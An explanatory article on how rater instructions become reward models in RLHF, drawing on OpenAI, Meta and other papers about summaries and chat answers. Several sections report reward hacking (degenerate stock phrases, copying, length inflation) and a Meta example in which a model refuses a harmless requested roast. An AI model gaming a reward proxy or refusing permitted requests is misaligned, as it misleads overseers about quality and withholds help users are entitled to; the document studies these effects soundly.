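# How written definitions of a good answer shape what language models are trained to do

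## How does a written definition become a reward?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it to imitate an enormous body of existing writing, which makes it fluent. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, points out that training by imitation treats inventing a fact as the same kind of mistake as choosing a different synonym. So developers add a later stage, in which somebody rates the model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

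Developers give raters a *task definition*, which is a written description of a good output. A *rater* may be a person (papers also say labeler, annotator or contractor) or another language model, called a *judge*.

A short written definition can shape a large amount of training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave raters four criteria for judging summaries of Reddit posts. A good summary should be useful, state the important points accurately, make sense on its own and include no information that the text doesn't contain. The raters made about 60,000 ratings, which were used to produce a score for training the model on two million summaries. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) described the same basic method behind general chat models such as ChatGPT and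 Claude. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, where reinforcement learning means training a model by scoring its attempts.

### The forms a definition takes

The most familiar form is an instruction document for people, and these documents vary a lot in how much they specify. Stiennon and colleagues wrote a fuller one than the four lines above. They listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in order of importance, but warned raters that no hard rule governs the trade-offs and that they would learn to make them through practice and feedback. Raters therefore learned much of the definition from worked examples, a shared chat room and occasional video calls. Ziegler and colleagues also supplied example comparisons with their instructions, and conceded that the instructions for their style tasks "do not completely define the task".

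However thorough the written definition is, only the raters' answers to a question become training data. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters which of four outputs was best. Stiennon and colleagues showed them two outputs and asked how confident they were that one was better than the other. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a model that searched the web and answered questions with references. They told raters to look for relevance, coherence and trustworthy support, and collected extra annotations through their interface. But training used only the final verdict of better, worse or equally good overall, so the instructions to raters could affect training only through that verdict.

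Ziegler and colleagues tried asking raters for a mark out of ten. Good raters used the scale differently from one another, and marks drifted during training as raters got used to the changing model. If marks bunched around 7 and 8, a careless rater could use a simple strategy to pass the quality checks. Asking raters to compare answers avoids most of these problems, though comparisons don't show why a rater preferred one answer.

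Developers give a judge the task definition as a prompt, along with the answer to rate. Both people and judges can also use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are checked separately. The results, usually weighted, are added up to give one score.

The weights deserve as much attention as the criteria. In an invented example, summary A scores 7 for accuracy and 4 for coverage (how much of the important content it includes), while summary B scores 5 and 7. B gets the higher total if the two criteria count equally, but A does if accuracy counts double.

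| Weighting | Summary A | Summary B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy counts double | 2 × 7 + 4 = 18 | 2 × 5 + 7 = 17 | A |
| Coverage counts double | 7 + 2 × 4 = 15 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | B |

The summaries are the same in every row. With equal weights, B beats A 12 to 11, and A scores higher only when accuracy has more than 1.5 times the weight of coverage. If the written definition is only "accurate and complete," each rater has to choose a ratio, probably without noticing.

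### From comparisons to a score

People can't rate every output a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what raters would think of a new output. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.

To fit that number to a pile of comparisons, they need a rule that connects rewards with choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that also underlies chess ratings:

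$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. An answer whose reward is one point higher has about a 73% chance, rising to about 88% at two points and 95% at three.

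Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from the raters' choices. The reward model scores both answers in each comparison, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the model scored the rater's preferred answer one point above the other answer, and about 1.31 if one point below. Training then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over all the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues used the natural extension of the formula to a choice among four answers, and Nakano and colleagues treated a tie as half a win for each answer.

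This formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to every reward changes nothing. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by giving the human-written summaries in their dataset an average reward of 0. The size of the difference reflects how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. A trivial flaw that every rater spots can therefore produce a larger difference than a serious one that half of them miss.

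If half the raters comparing summaries A and B count accuracy double and the other half count coverage double, the votes split evenly and the best-fitting reward gap is zero. The reward model then scores the two summaries as equally good, even though every rater clearly prefers one of them. If 73% of the raters had counted accuracy double, A's reward would have been one point higher than B's.

### From the score to the model's behaviour

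Developers call the model they are training the *policy*. They optimise it by letting it write answers, scoring them with the reward model and shifting its probabilities towards the answers that score well. Without a further constraint, this soon goes wrong. When Ziegler and colleagues trained an unconstrained policy on a positive-sentiment score, it produced strings of exclamation marks and repeated words like "easily easily easily".

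The usual remedy is to subtract a charge for straying from the starting model. The training procedure then maximises the average of

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to that answer, and $\rho(y \mid x)$ the probability that the starting model gave to it. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In words, the objective is expected reward minus a KL penalty.

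Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.05 in their main runs. At that setting, if training makes a summary 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start, the log term is about 10 and the penalty is only half a point of reward. Ziegler and colleagues give an exact formula for the policy that would maximise this objective. That policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta$ at 0.05, if one answer scores a tenth of a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other becomes about seven times what it was before. A tenth of a point corresponds to raters preferring one answer to the other by 52% to 48%, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Real training runs stop short of this ideal, but the calculation shows why training amplifies small errors in a reward model.

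The KL penalty keeps the policy varied and its outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model had data. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters only about style, such as which continuation of a story was the most "positive and happy", and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The written instructions therefore described only part of what the system rewarded.

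A simpler way to use a reward model requires no further training. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Nakano and colleagues found that raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers produced after reinforcement learning against a reward model. They suggest that the extra attempts helped partly because the model could visit many more websites and judge what it had found afterwards.

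Best-of-n applies mild optimization pressure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures it by KL divergence, the same scale used for reinforcement learning. Selecting the best of n answers shifts the distribution of answers by $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 for n = 64. Reaching 10, as reinforcement learning routinely does, would take around 60,000 answers per question.

### Where the meaning can get lost

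The reward is a *proxy*, a measured score that stands in for the quality people want. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, applies to every proxy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model may predict raters' choices well on ordinary answers but poorly on the unusual answers that optimisation produces. *Proxy gaming*, also known as reward hacking, means raising the proxy score while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this effect by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarisation, quality usually starts to fall at a KL divergence of about 10 from the original model.

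That post assumes access to the true objective, and it acknowledges that human preferences can themselves fail to measure what matters. In practice, meaning can be lost at four steps: from intention to written definition, from definition to rating, from rating to reward, and from reward to behaviour.

The writer of a definition has to put an intention into words, and can leave part of it out. Ziegler and colleagues wanted summaries that captured the point of an article. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying, so a summary that copied whole sentences from the source broke no rule.

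The people who apply a written definition have limited time. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the announcement of the same experiments, the researchers say that raters could work very fast by picking whatever summary copied from the source, a shortcut that was not in the instructions. Even careful readers of the same text disagree. When two of the researchers independently picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 61% of the time, where chance would give 25%. A researcher and a hired rater agreed 38% of the time, according to the paper's appendix. (The body of the paper gives 46%, which the appendix reports as the figure for two hired raters.) Stiennon and colleagues wrote longer instructions and had far more contact with their raters, and their researchers and raters agreed on 77% of two-way choices, where chance would give 50%. The two experiments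 differ in too many ways to attribute the higher agreement to the longer instructions alone, and the close supervision may well have contributed more.

Turning ratings into a reward loses some of the written definition, because the reward model sees a limited number of comparisons and learns whatever patterns fit them, wanted or not. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary. When an edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, even though the instructions did not say that longer summaries were better. Lambert and colleagues have this sort of gap in mind when they describe a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values.

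The last step is training the model on the reward, and a programming mistake can ruin it even if the reward model is perfect. Ziegler and colleagues made such a mistake when training a model to continue stories in a happy tone. They had sensibly instructed raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if it expressed a positive attitude. Then a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy towards whatever raters liked least.

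The bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well as the reward, so the policy was still penalised for straying from natural language. Had only the reward been flipped, that penalty would have become a bonus, and the policy would normally have produced gibberish. Training pushed the policy towards fluent English that would get the lowest possible rating. The instructions very clearly assigned that rating to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening it was asked to continue.

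The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can by pulling a cord. Their system only let raters pick the best of four continuations, so raters could not report that all four were terrible.

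## What counts as a good summary?

Summaries make a good first case because Stiennon and colleagues published both their instructions to raters and a detailed account of what their models learned. Their 2020 work trained models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site. The largest had 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by today's standards. Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short version in their own words. The researchers used these as reference summaries to compare with the models' summaries.

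In "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", the researchers wanted the best possible summary of a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens, or about 35 words. (A token is one of the small pieces of text that a language model predicts.) They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to somebody who could read only the summary. "Best" meant best in their own judgement, and they hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves.

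### Six qualities and four scales

The instructions for comparing two summaries roughly define a good summary as a shorter text that keeps the essence, purpose and information of the original. They then give raters six questions to consider, with more weight on the ones near the top.

| Quality | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Essence | Does the summary represent the post well? |
| Clarity | Is it easy to read, with clearly expressed ideas? |
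| Accuracy | Does it contain the same information as the post? |
| Purpose | Does it serve the same purpose as the post? |
| Concision | Is it short and to the point? |
| Style | Is its style the same as the post's? |

Some of these criteria make sense mainly for Reddit. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships, and many asked for advice, so a summary with the same purpose usually had to include the poster's question. The accuracy question is odd if a rater takes it literally, because it then partly requires completeness, and 35 words can't contain all the information in a post ten times as long. Such a rater could treat an omission as an inaccuracy.

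The researchers separated those two ideas in a second set of instructions, for scoring single summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Here an accurate summary adds nothing, contradicts nothing and doesn't mix people up, while coverage deals with what is missing. Any detail that isn't in the post limits accuracy to 5, and a substantial one brings it down to 4. A summary that lacks one important piece of information gets a 4 for coverage.

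The limit applies only to the accuracy score. In one published example, a young man isn't sure whether the girl he is dating sees it as a relationship, but his own TL;DR claims that "feelings were obviously mutual". That TL;DR scored 4 for accuracy but 7 for coverage and 6 overall. Another summary was just the title of a post, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?" It scored 7 for accuracy and coherence, but 3 for coverage and 2 overall. Models with high coverage scores also had high overall scores, while all the models did well on coherence. Training on ratings improved coverage the most. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries.

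The researchers trained the reward model only on the comparisons, so the strict rule about unsupported details affected how they measured their models but not what they rewarded. In a comparison, each rater had to decide how much an inaccuracy mattered. In one case, a woman planning her wedding fears that trying on dresses will make her cry about the mother who left her, and that this will offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A mentions the dresses and the bridal party, but it also says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says. Summary B says only that she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the situation. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this example from ten contested ones because it illustrated the trade-off between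 accuracy and coverage so well, so it can't be used to judge how common such cases were.

The researchers changed the instructions when they tested the models on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They told raters to care less about whether a summary matched the intent of the article, which had been important for Reddit posts. They also told raters to care less about how smoothly the sentences ran, because the reference summaries in that dataset had started out as bullet points and would otherwise have lost marks. This made the comparison with the references fairer, but people reading the news probably don't want choppier sentences.

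### Writing and testing the instructions

The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, alongside a few hired raters, and talked through their disagreements. They then drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before using the 1-to-7 scales widely, the researchers also ran a trial with a few raters to find confusing passages.

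Before seeing a post, raters had to write down what they took each summary to mean, in notes the researchers called "naive interpretations". Someone who has already read the post can fill gaps in a summary without noticing, so this step exposed ambiguities that raters would otherwise have missed. It also briefly put raters in the position of the summary's intended reader.

Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure disagreement and show raters where they differed from others. The researchers also checked whether raters' standards changed gradually over time. Most batches included comparisons between the reference summaries and the output of a supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. A shift in raters' preference between the two would probably have meant that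 their standards had shifted, but the preference stayed about the same.

The 77% agreement between raters and researchers came from one set of comparisons, on which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so these figures don't show that the raters were better at the task than the researchers, but they suggest that the raters had learned about as much of the researchers' standard as there was to learn. Across all the data used to train the reward model, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

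Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Much of the original disagreement may have come from oversights and misreadings, which discussion can fix, although people who talk also persuade each other. Taking the majority choice of three raters also raised agreement with researchers, from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected only one rating per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

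Raters agreed less often when the summaries they compared were better. Two raters agreed about 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from the larger supervised model, but about 60% of the time on pairs from the policy trained on ratings. The second figure is uncertain by about six points either way, but a drop makes sense because two good summaries of the same post tend to make different trade-offs, and the instructions don't settle which is better.

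All these figures use the researchers' own judgement as the standard. Stiennon and colleagues thought this was reasonable for summaries, where deciding what is good is "fairly straightforward". Where people disagree about what a model should do, they recommended that members of the affected groups help define good behaviour and work as raters.

### Length, and training too hard

Although the researchers had asked for concision, their trained models wrote summaries close to the upper length limit. Raters liked them, and preferred those of the larger policy to the references about 70% of the time. To find out how much of this was due to length, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the comparisons, using the policy that wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. It amounts to adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

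$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the estimated quality of the two policies, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero and the formula gives the preference after controlling for length, which was about 65% for the larger policy. Length accounted for about a third of that policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

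Most of the improvement therefore had nothing to do with length. I wouldn't call all of the remainder gaming, either.

A summary of 45 tokens can cover more of a post than one of 30, and that coverage is useful. Summaries also stayed short largely because of the length limit. When even the longest candidate is about 35 words, a rater has little reason to mark it down for rambling.

The reward model's bias towards length is harder to defend. It undervalued human edits that improved a summary by shortening it, but when edits improved a summary by adding words, it scored the edited version higher 89.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as people preferred it (88.6%). In another test, which compared a post's title with the same title written twice, the larger reward model scored the doubled title higher about 42% of the time.

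The reward models could also score a summary higher just because it contained a common phrase. On r/tifu, a section of Reddit for embarrassing stories, people aren't usually asking for advice. The researchers took reference summaries of those posts and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two times in three, and the larger one about one time in four. Many of the other posts did ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned to reward the question itself, whether or not it fit the post.

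Training harder against a reward model made such errors much worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier reward model, with a weaker KL penalty each time, and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. A little training improved the summaries, but more training made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that raters would like them. Eventually, summaries with higher rewards tended to be worse.

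The main 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 14 from its starting point, but the researchers also published samples from a policy that had reached 250. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics, it wrote a summary beginning "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of different posts conveyed the rough gist of each but repeated the same stock phrases, including "stubbornly", "reasonable compromise offer", "negatively effecting" and a closing "pls halp". Raters disliked these summaries, as expected from their instructions, so the fault was in the reward model and not in the written definition.

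Using a fixed formula instead of a reward model didn't solve the problem. ROUGE, a long-established automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. When the researchers used it to select the best of many summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models. On summaries from the policy trained on ratings, ROUGE scores matched raters' preferences about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

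### Copying from the source

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had a different problem. Their instructions didn't mention copying, and their policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It copied the first three words of news articles 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative label such as "Winner:".

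The researchers also trained a version that first learned to imitate human-written summaries. It copied far less, but when they checked 30 summaries of each kind, it had made many more statements that the source didn't support.

| Training | Whole sentences copied: Reddit, news | Accurate summaries out of 30: Reddit, news |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 71%, 98% | 26, 29 |
| Human-written summaries, then ratings | 6%, 30% | 11, 20 |

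Raters preferred the copying policy to the other policy on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. Their choice was sensible given the error rates and the instructions, which emphasised accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that training reinforced copying because the original model was accurate when it copied.

Raters preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI disagreed, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They attributed the preference to raters taking the shortcut of choosing whatever copied from the source. The raters also preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit. The researchers warned that such results are "perilous" when the same group of raters supplies both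 the training data and the evaluation.

In their 2020 experiments, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters closely, yet on news articles those raters also preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries. This time the researchers examined the ratings and found 20 cases out of 143 in which raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, often because their writers had assumed that readers would see the headline, and ten included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had been reasonable. Some of the apparent carelessness in 2019 may therefore have been a fair response to poor reference summaries, at least for news.

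The result was completely different on Reddit posts, where summaries made by copying sentences did badly with the 2020 raters. The trained policy didn't turn to copying either, and its summaries shared slightly fewer word pairs with the original posts than the supervised model's did (46% against 49%).

The published excerpts of the longer instructions contain no rule against copying, so the instructions may not explain why copying fell. Stiennon and colleagues started with a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, and in 2019 that step alone had cut copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%. They also filtered the posts and reference summaries for quality. Closer supervision of raters probably helped, but nobody tested these changes separately.

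### Guidelines for whole books

The following year, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the definition for novels. Reading a whole book took a rater more than 12 hours, so the model summarised passages of about 600 tokens, then summarised groups of those summaries, until a single summary covered the book. Raters judged the summaries at each stage.

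Their three main criteria were coverage, accuracy and coherence. They changed coverage so that raters were to penalise a summary for including trivial details as well as for omitting something important. This made concision part of coverage, whereas the 2020 list had ranked it separately and near the bottom. A fourth criterion, abstraction, favoured larger arcs and themes over a list of events. It applied mainly to the later stages, and raters decided for themselves how much it mattered.

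The researchers also added a rule about length to the guidelines because of the 2020 results. Raters had to judge each summary relative to its length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other had 200, raters had to decide which used its tokens better. The longer summary could still win, but only if the extra words were useful enough to justify including them.

Wu and colleagues report that length had an insignificant effect on quality, and that summaries didn't often reach the maximum length. This is encouraging, but they didn't train a second model without the rule. They had also asked people to write example summaries at a range of lengths, which could have had a similar effect.

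Dividing up the book weakened the accuracy criterion. Raters compared each summary with the text the model had been given, which after the first stage consisted of other summaries. If an early summary contained a mistake, a later one could repeat it and still count as accurate. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a request for "her hand in marriage". Mistakes like this can accumulate, and summaries of complete books scored well below those from any individual stage.

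The abstraction criterion had limited success. The finished summaries often read like lists of events, even though raters had guidelines to mark such summaries down. Wu and colleagues had difficulty training the model on the later stages, where abstraction mattered most, so a better description of abstraction might not have helped much.

### Reusing the 2020 wording

Because Stiennon and colleagues published their instructions, any developer can paste them into a prompt for a judge. The wording still reflects the assumptions of the original project. Matching the source's purpose and style makes sense when summarizing a Reddit post that asks for advice, but the researchers emphasized intent less when they moved to news.

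The list of six qualities also relied on a separate length limit. Without that limit, only the fifth item restrains length, and it ranks below whether the summary contains the same information as the original. This order gives a judge good reason to favour long summaries. Adding the budget rule from the book guidelines would help.

The developer can't paste in the practice and feedback that taught the original raters to handle trade-offs. A judge given only the prompt has to settle them with the preferences it already has, even in cases like the wedding post, where trained raters split four to three. The 77% agreement rate applies to those trained raters, so a developer who reuses the wording has to measure the judge's agreement with people separately.

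## What counts as a helpful and concise answer?

People ask a chat model for poems, cover letters and medical advice as well as summaries, so its raters need a definition of a good answer that covers all of these. OpenAI published an early one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how the company built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors rated the answers, ranking four to nine for each prompt from best to worst. The researchers then turned each ranking into pairs, 36 for a ranking of nine answers, to train a reward model. Most of these prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website.

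### Helpful, truthful and harmless

OpenAI asked its raters to look for three qualities.

| Quality | Meaning | Some of the examples given to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Follows the user's intention and helps with the task | Answering the question the person meant to ask; asking for clarification if the request is too confusing; not rambling |
| Truthful | Gives accurate information and doesn't mislead | Adding no details to a summary; correcting a false premise in a question |
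| Harmless | Causes no physical, psychological or social harm, and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions | Avoiding biased language; not giving bad real-world advice |

The researchers wanted to measure honesty, but that requires comparing what a model writes with what it believes, which they had no way to find out. They measured truthfulness instead. They also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how somebody would use it. They switched to narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

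When the qualities conflicted, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. They could put helpfulness first only if the answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications.

Suppose somebody asks for a week of dinner ideas. One answer gives a full plan but understates a cooking time by five minutes, and the other is accurate but suggests only two meals. The exception applies, so the full plan should rank higher. If the question is about a week of medication and the fuller answer gets a dose slightly wrong, the exception doesn't apply and the accurate answer should rank higher.

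The rule doesn't define "much", and the researchers told raters to use their best judgement. For borderline cases, they suggested that raters ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

### Training on one definition and testing on another

That rule comes from the instructions for the final evaluation. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the evaluation they reversed the order, "since this is what we really care about".

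They had reasons for not training the model on their preferred order of priorities. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and whether a request is harmful depends on the application. Toxic text is harmful in a chatbot but useful to somebody building a toxicity detector. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would refuse innocent requests.

The reward model could learn only from the order of priorities in the training instructions. If a user asked for an abusive message, those instructions favoured an answer that supplied it over one that declined, while the evaluation instructions favoured the refusal. The finished model behaved much as the training priorities would predict, following the user's instructions in most cases even if that could cause harm. The researchers called this perhaps its greatest limitation. It wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3,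 the model they had started from, when they explicitly asked for it, but was less toxic than GPT-3 when they asked for respectful text. They didn't train a second model with the priorities reversed, so nobody knows how much of this behaviour came from the instructions.

The difference between the two definitions also makes the headline result harder to interpret. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. But only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model involved sensitive content. On most other requests, helpfulness and harmlessness rarely conflict, so raters using either definition would usually prefer the same answer. A model can therefore have a high overall win rate and still do badly on prompts where the two definitions favor different answers. A developer would have to score those prompts separately to find out.

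Developers who copy OpenAI's published instructions are copying the version used for evaluation. The training that produced InstructGPT's good results had different priorities.

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of chat models for which Meta used separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a separate reward model for each, so individual raters didn't have to settle conflicts between the two. With two scores, a developer can tell whether an answer did badly because it was unhelpful or because it was dangerous, which a single ranking can't show. The developer can also change how much safety counts without collecting new ratings, and the formula that combines the scores is a written rule that other people can inspect.

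Separate guidelines can still produce answers that some users wouldn't want. In one of Meta's published training examples, a user asks the model to "roast" them brutally, with swearing. In the recommended answer, the model declines, says vulgar language is never acceptable and offers constructive feedback instead. A rater who put helpfulness first would probably have marked that answer down, because the user had asked for jokes at their own expense.

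Meta's human raters checked answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts for safety violations, but Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards probably favour their own models. Testing a model against the same standards used to train it shows how well it follows them, but not whether they are any good. As a partial check, Meta also asked GPT-4, which hadn't been subject to its guidance, to compare the models' answers.

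### Why long answers win

OpenAI gave its raters examples of helpfulness, which included not being overly long or rambling and not repeating information from the question. Raters also gave each answer a dozen separate ratings, on matters such as invented facts and sexual content, but none of these was about length.

A definition like this can still favour long answers, because omissions are easier to see than padding. A rater comparing two answers can see from the longer one what the shorter one left out. To notice padding, she has to decide whether each sentence could be cut without making the answer worse, and any sentence might be useful to somebody. Detail also looks like effort, and a rater who can't check the facts may take it as a sign of knowledge. Raters are paid to read both answers, so length may bother them less than it bothers a user with a quick question.

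Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much this matters in training. They used three sets of comparisons: human ratings of long answers from the WebGPT project, answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange with upvotes as ratings, and conversations from the RLCD dataset, in which a language model had deliberately written better and worse replies. For each set, they trained a reward model and then a policy with 7 billion parameters.

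They grouped answers by length into 20-token ranges and compared each group's average reward before and after training. An improvement within a group has little to do with length. The rest of the gain comes from the policy writing more answers in the longer groups, which already had higher rewards.

They also trained policies with no reward model at all, using only a score for length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

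Here $L$ is a target length, such as 156 tokens for the WebGPT questions. Regardless of content, an answer of exactly that length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
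| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The win rates are measured against the model before this training. On the WebGPT questions, almost all of the increase in reward came from writing longer answers. In all three settings, a formula that ignored the answers' content did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The Stack Exchange policy relied less on length, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit when training started.

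The win rates came from simulated raters built on OpenAI's models, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these raters may have a length bias of their own. But another of their tests suggests that such a bias doesn't fully explain the win rates. When they took the original model and kept the longest of eight answers to each WebGPT question, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. They explain that the KL penalty stopped this policy from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it learned to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

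These results are a stronger criticism of the reward models than of the raters. Raters may have had good reasons for preferring many of the longer answers, but the reward models learned little beyond length. A separate paper, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), found a similar pattern in a reward model trained on general conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Across the 4,000 answers it scored, longer ones tended to get higher scores.

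### Making the reward depend less on length

The obvious remedy is to charge for length. Singhal and colleagues tried adding this term to the reward:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\text{length of } y}{N}\right)\sigma$$

$N$ is a maximum length and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of recent rewards. If $N$ is 200 tokens, a 100-token answer gets a bonus of half of $\sigma$, a 200-token answer gets nothing and a longer one loses points. The policy will still write more if the extra words raise the reward model's score by more than the length adjustment takes away.

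The length penalty often stopped training from working. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange questions, the policy's reward did not increase. On RLCD, average length fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated raters preferred the shorter answers to the standard policy's only 44% of the time.

A less direct change did better on the WebGPT questions. The researchers rescaled each reward using the average and spread of recent rewards, a technique other developers had used to keep training stable. This cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated raters chose the shorter answers 49% of the time, which was not statistically different from an even split. The extra hundred or so tokens had apparently not made the answers better by the raters' standards. But on RLCD, the same change cut length only slightly, and the win rate against the standard policy was 41%.

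Singhal and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model. They balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that the preferred answer was no longer usually the longer one. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to slightly below zero, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting which answer raters preferred also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The model had apparently relied mostly on length, although balancing may also have left it with less data to learn from. Adding artificial comparisons to the data worked better. It halved the correlation to 0.35 and kept accuracy at 62.5%.

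*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes adding a term to a reward model's training to stop it from learning accidental links, such as the one between length and quality. In the experiments, this gave better results than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, and the model ranked shorter answers higher when the term was stronger.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) addresses a different weakness of the simple penalty, which is that it subtracts the same amount for every extra token. Extra length may raise a reward model's score a lot between 50 and 100 tokens but very little between 500 and 550. The method therefore uses a small additional model to learn how the score varies with length. The researchers report improvements on several benchmarks, both when choosing the best of several answers and when training directly on comparisons.

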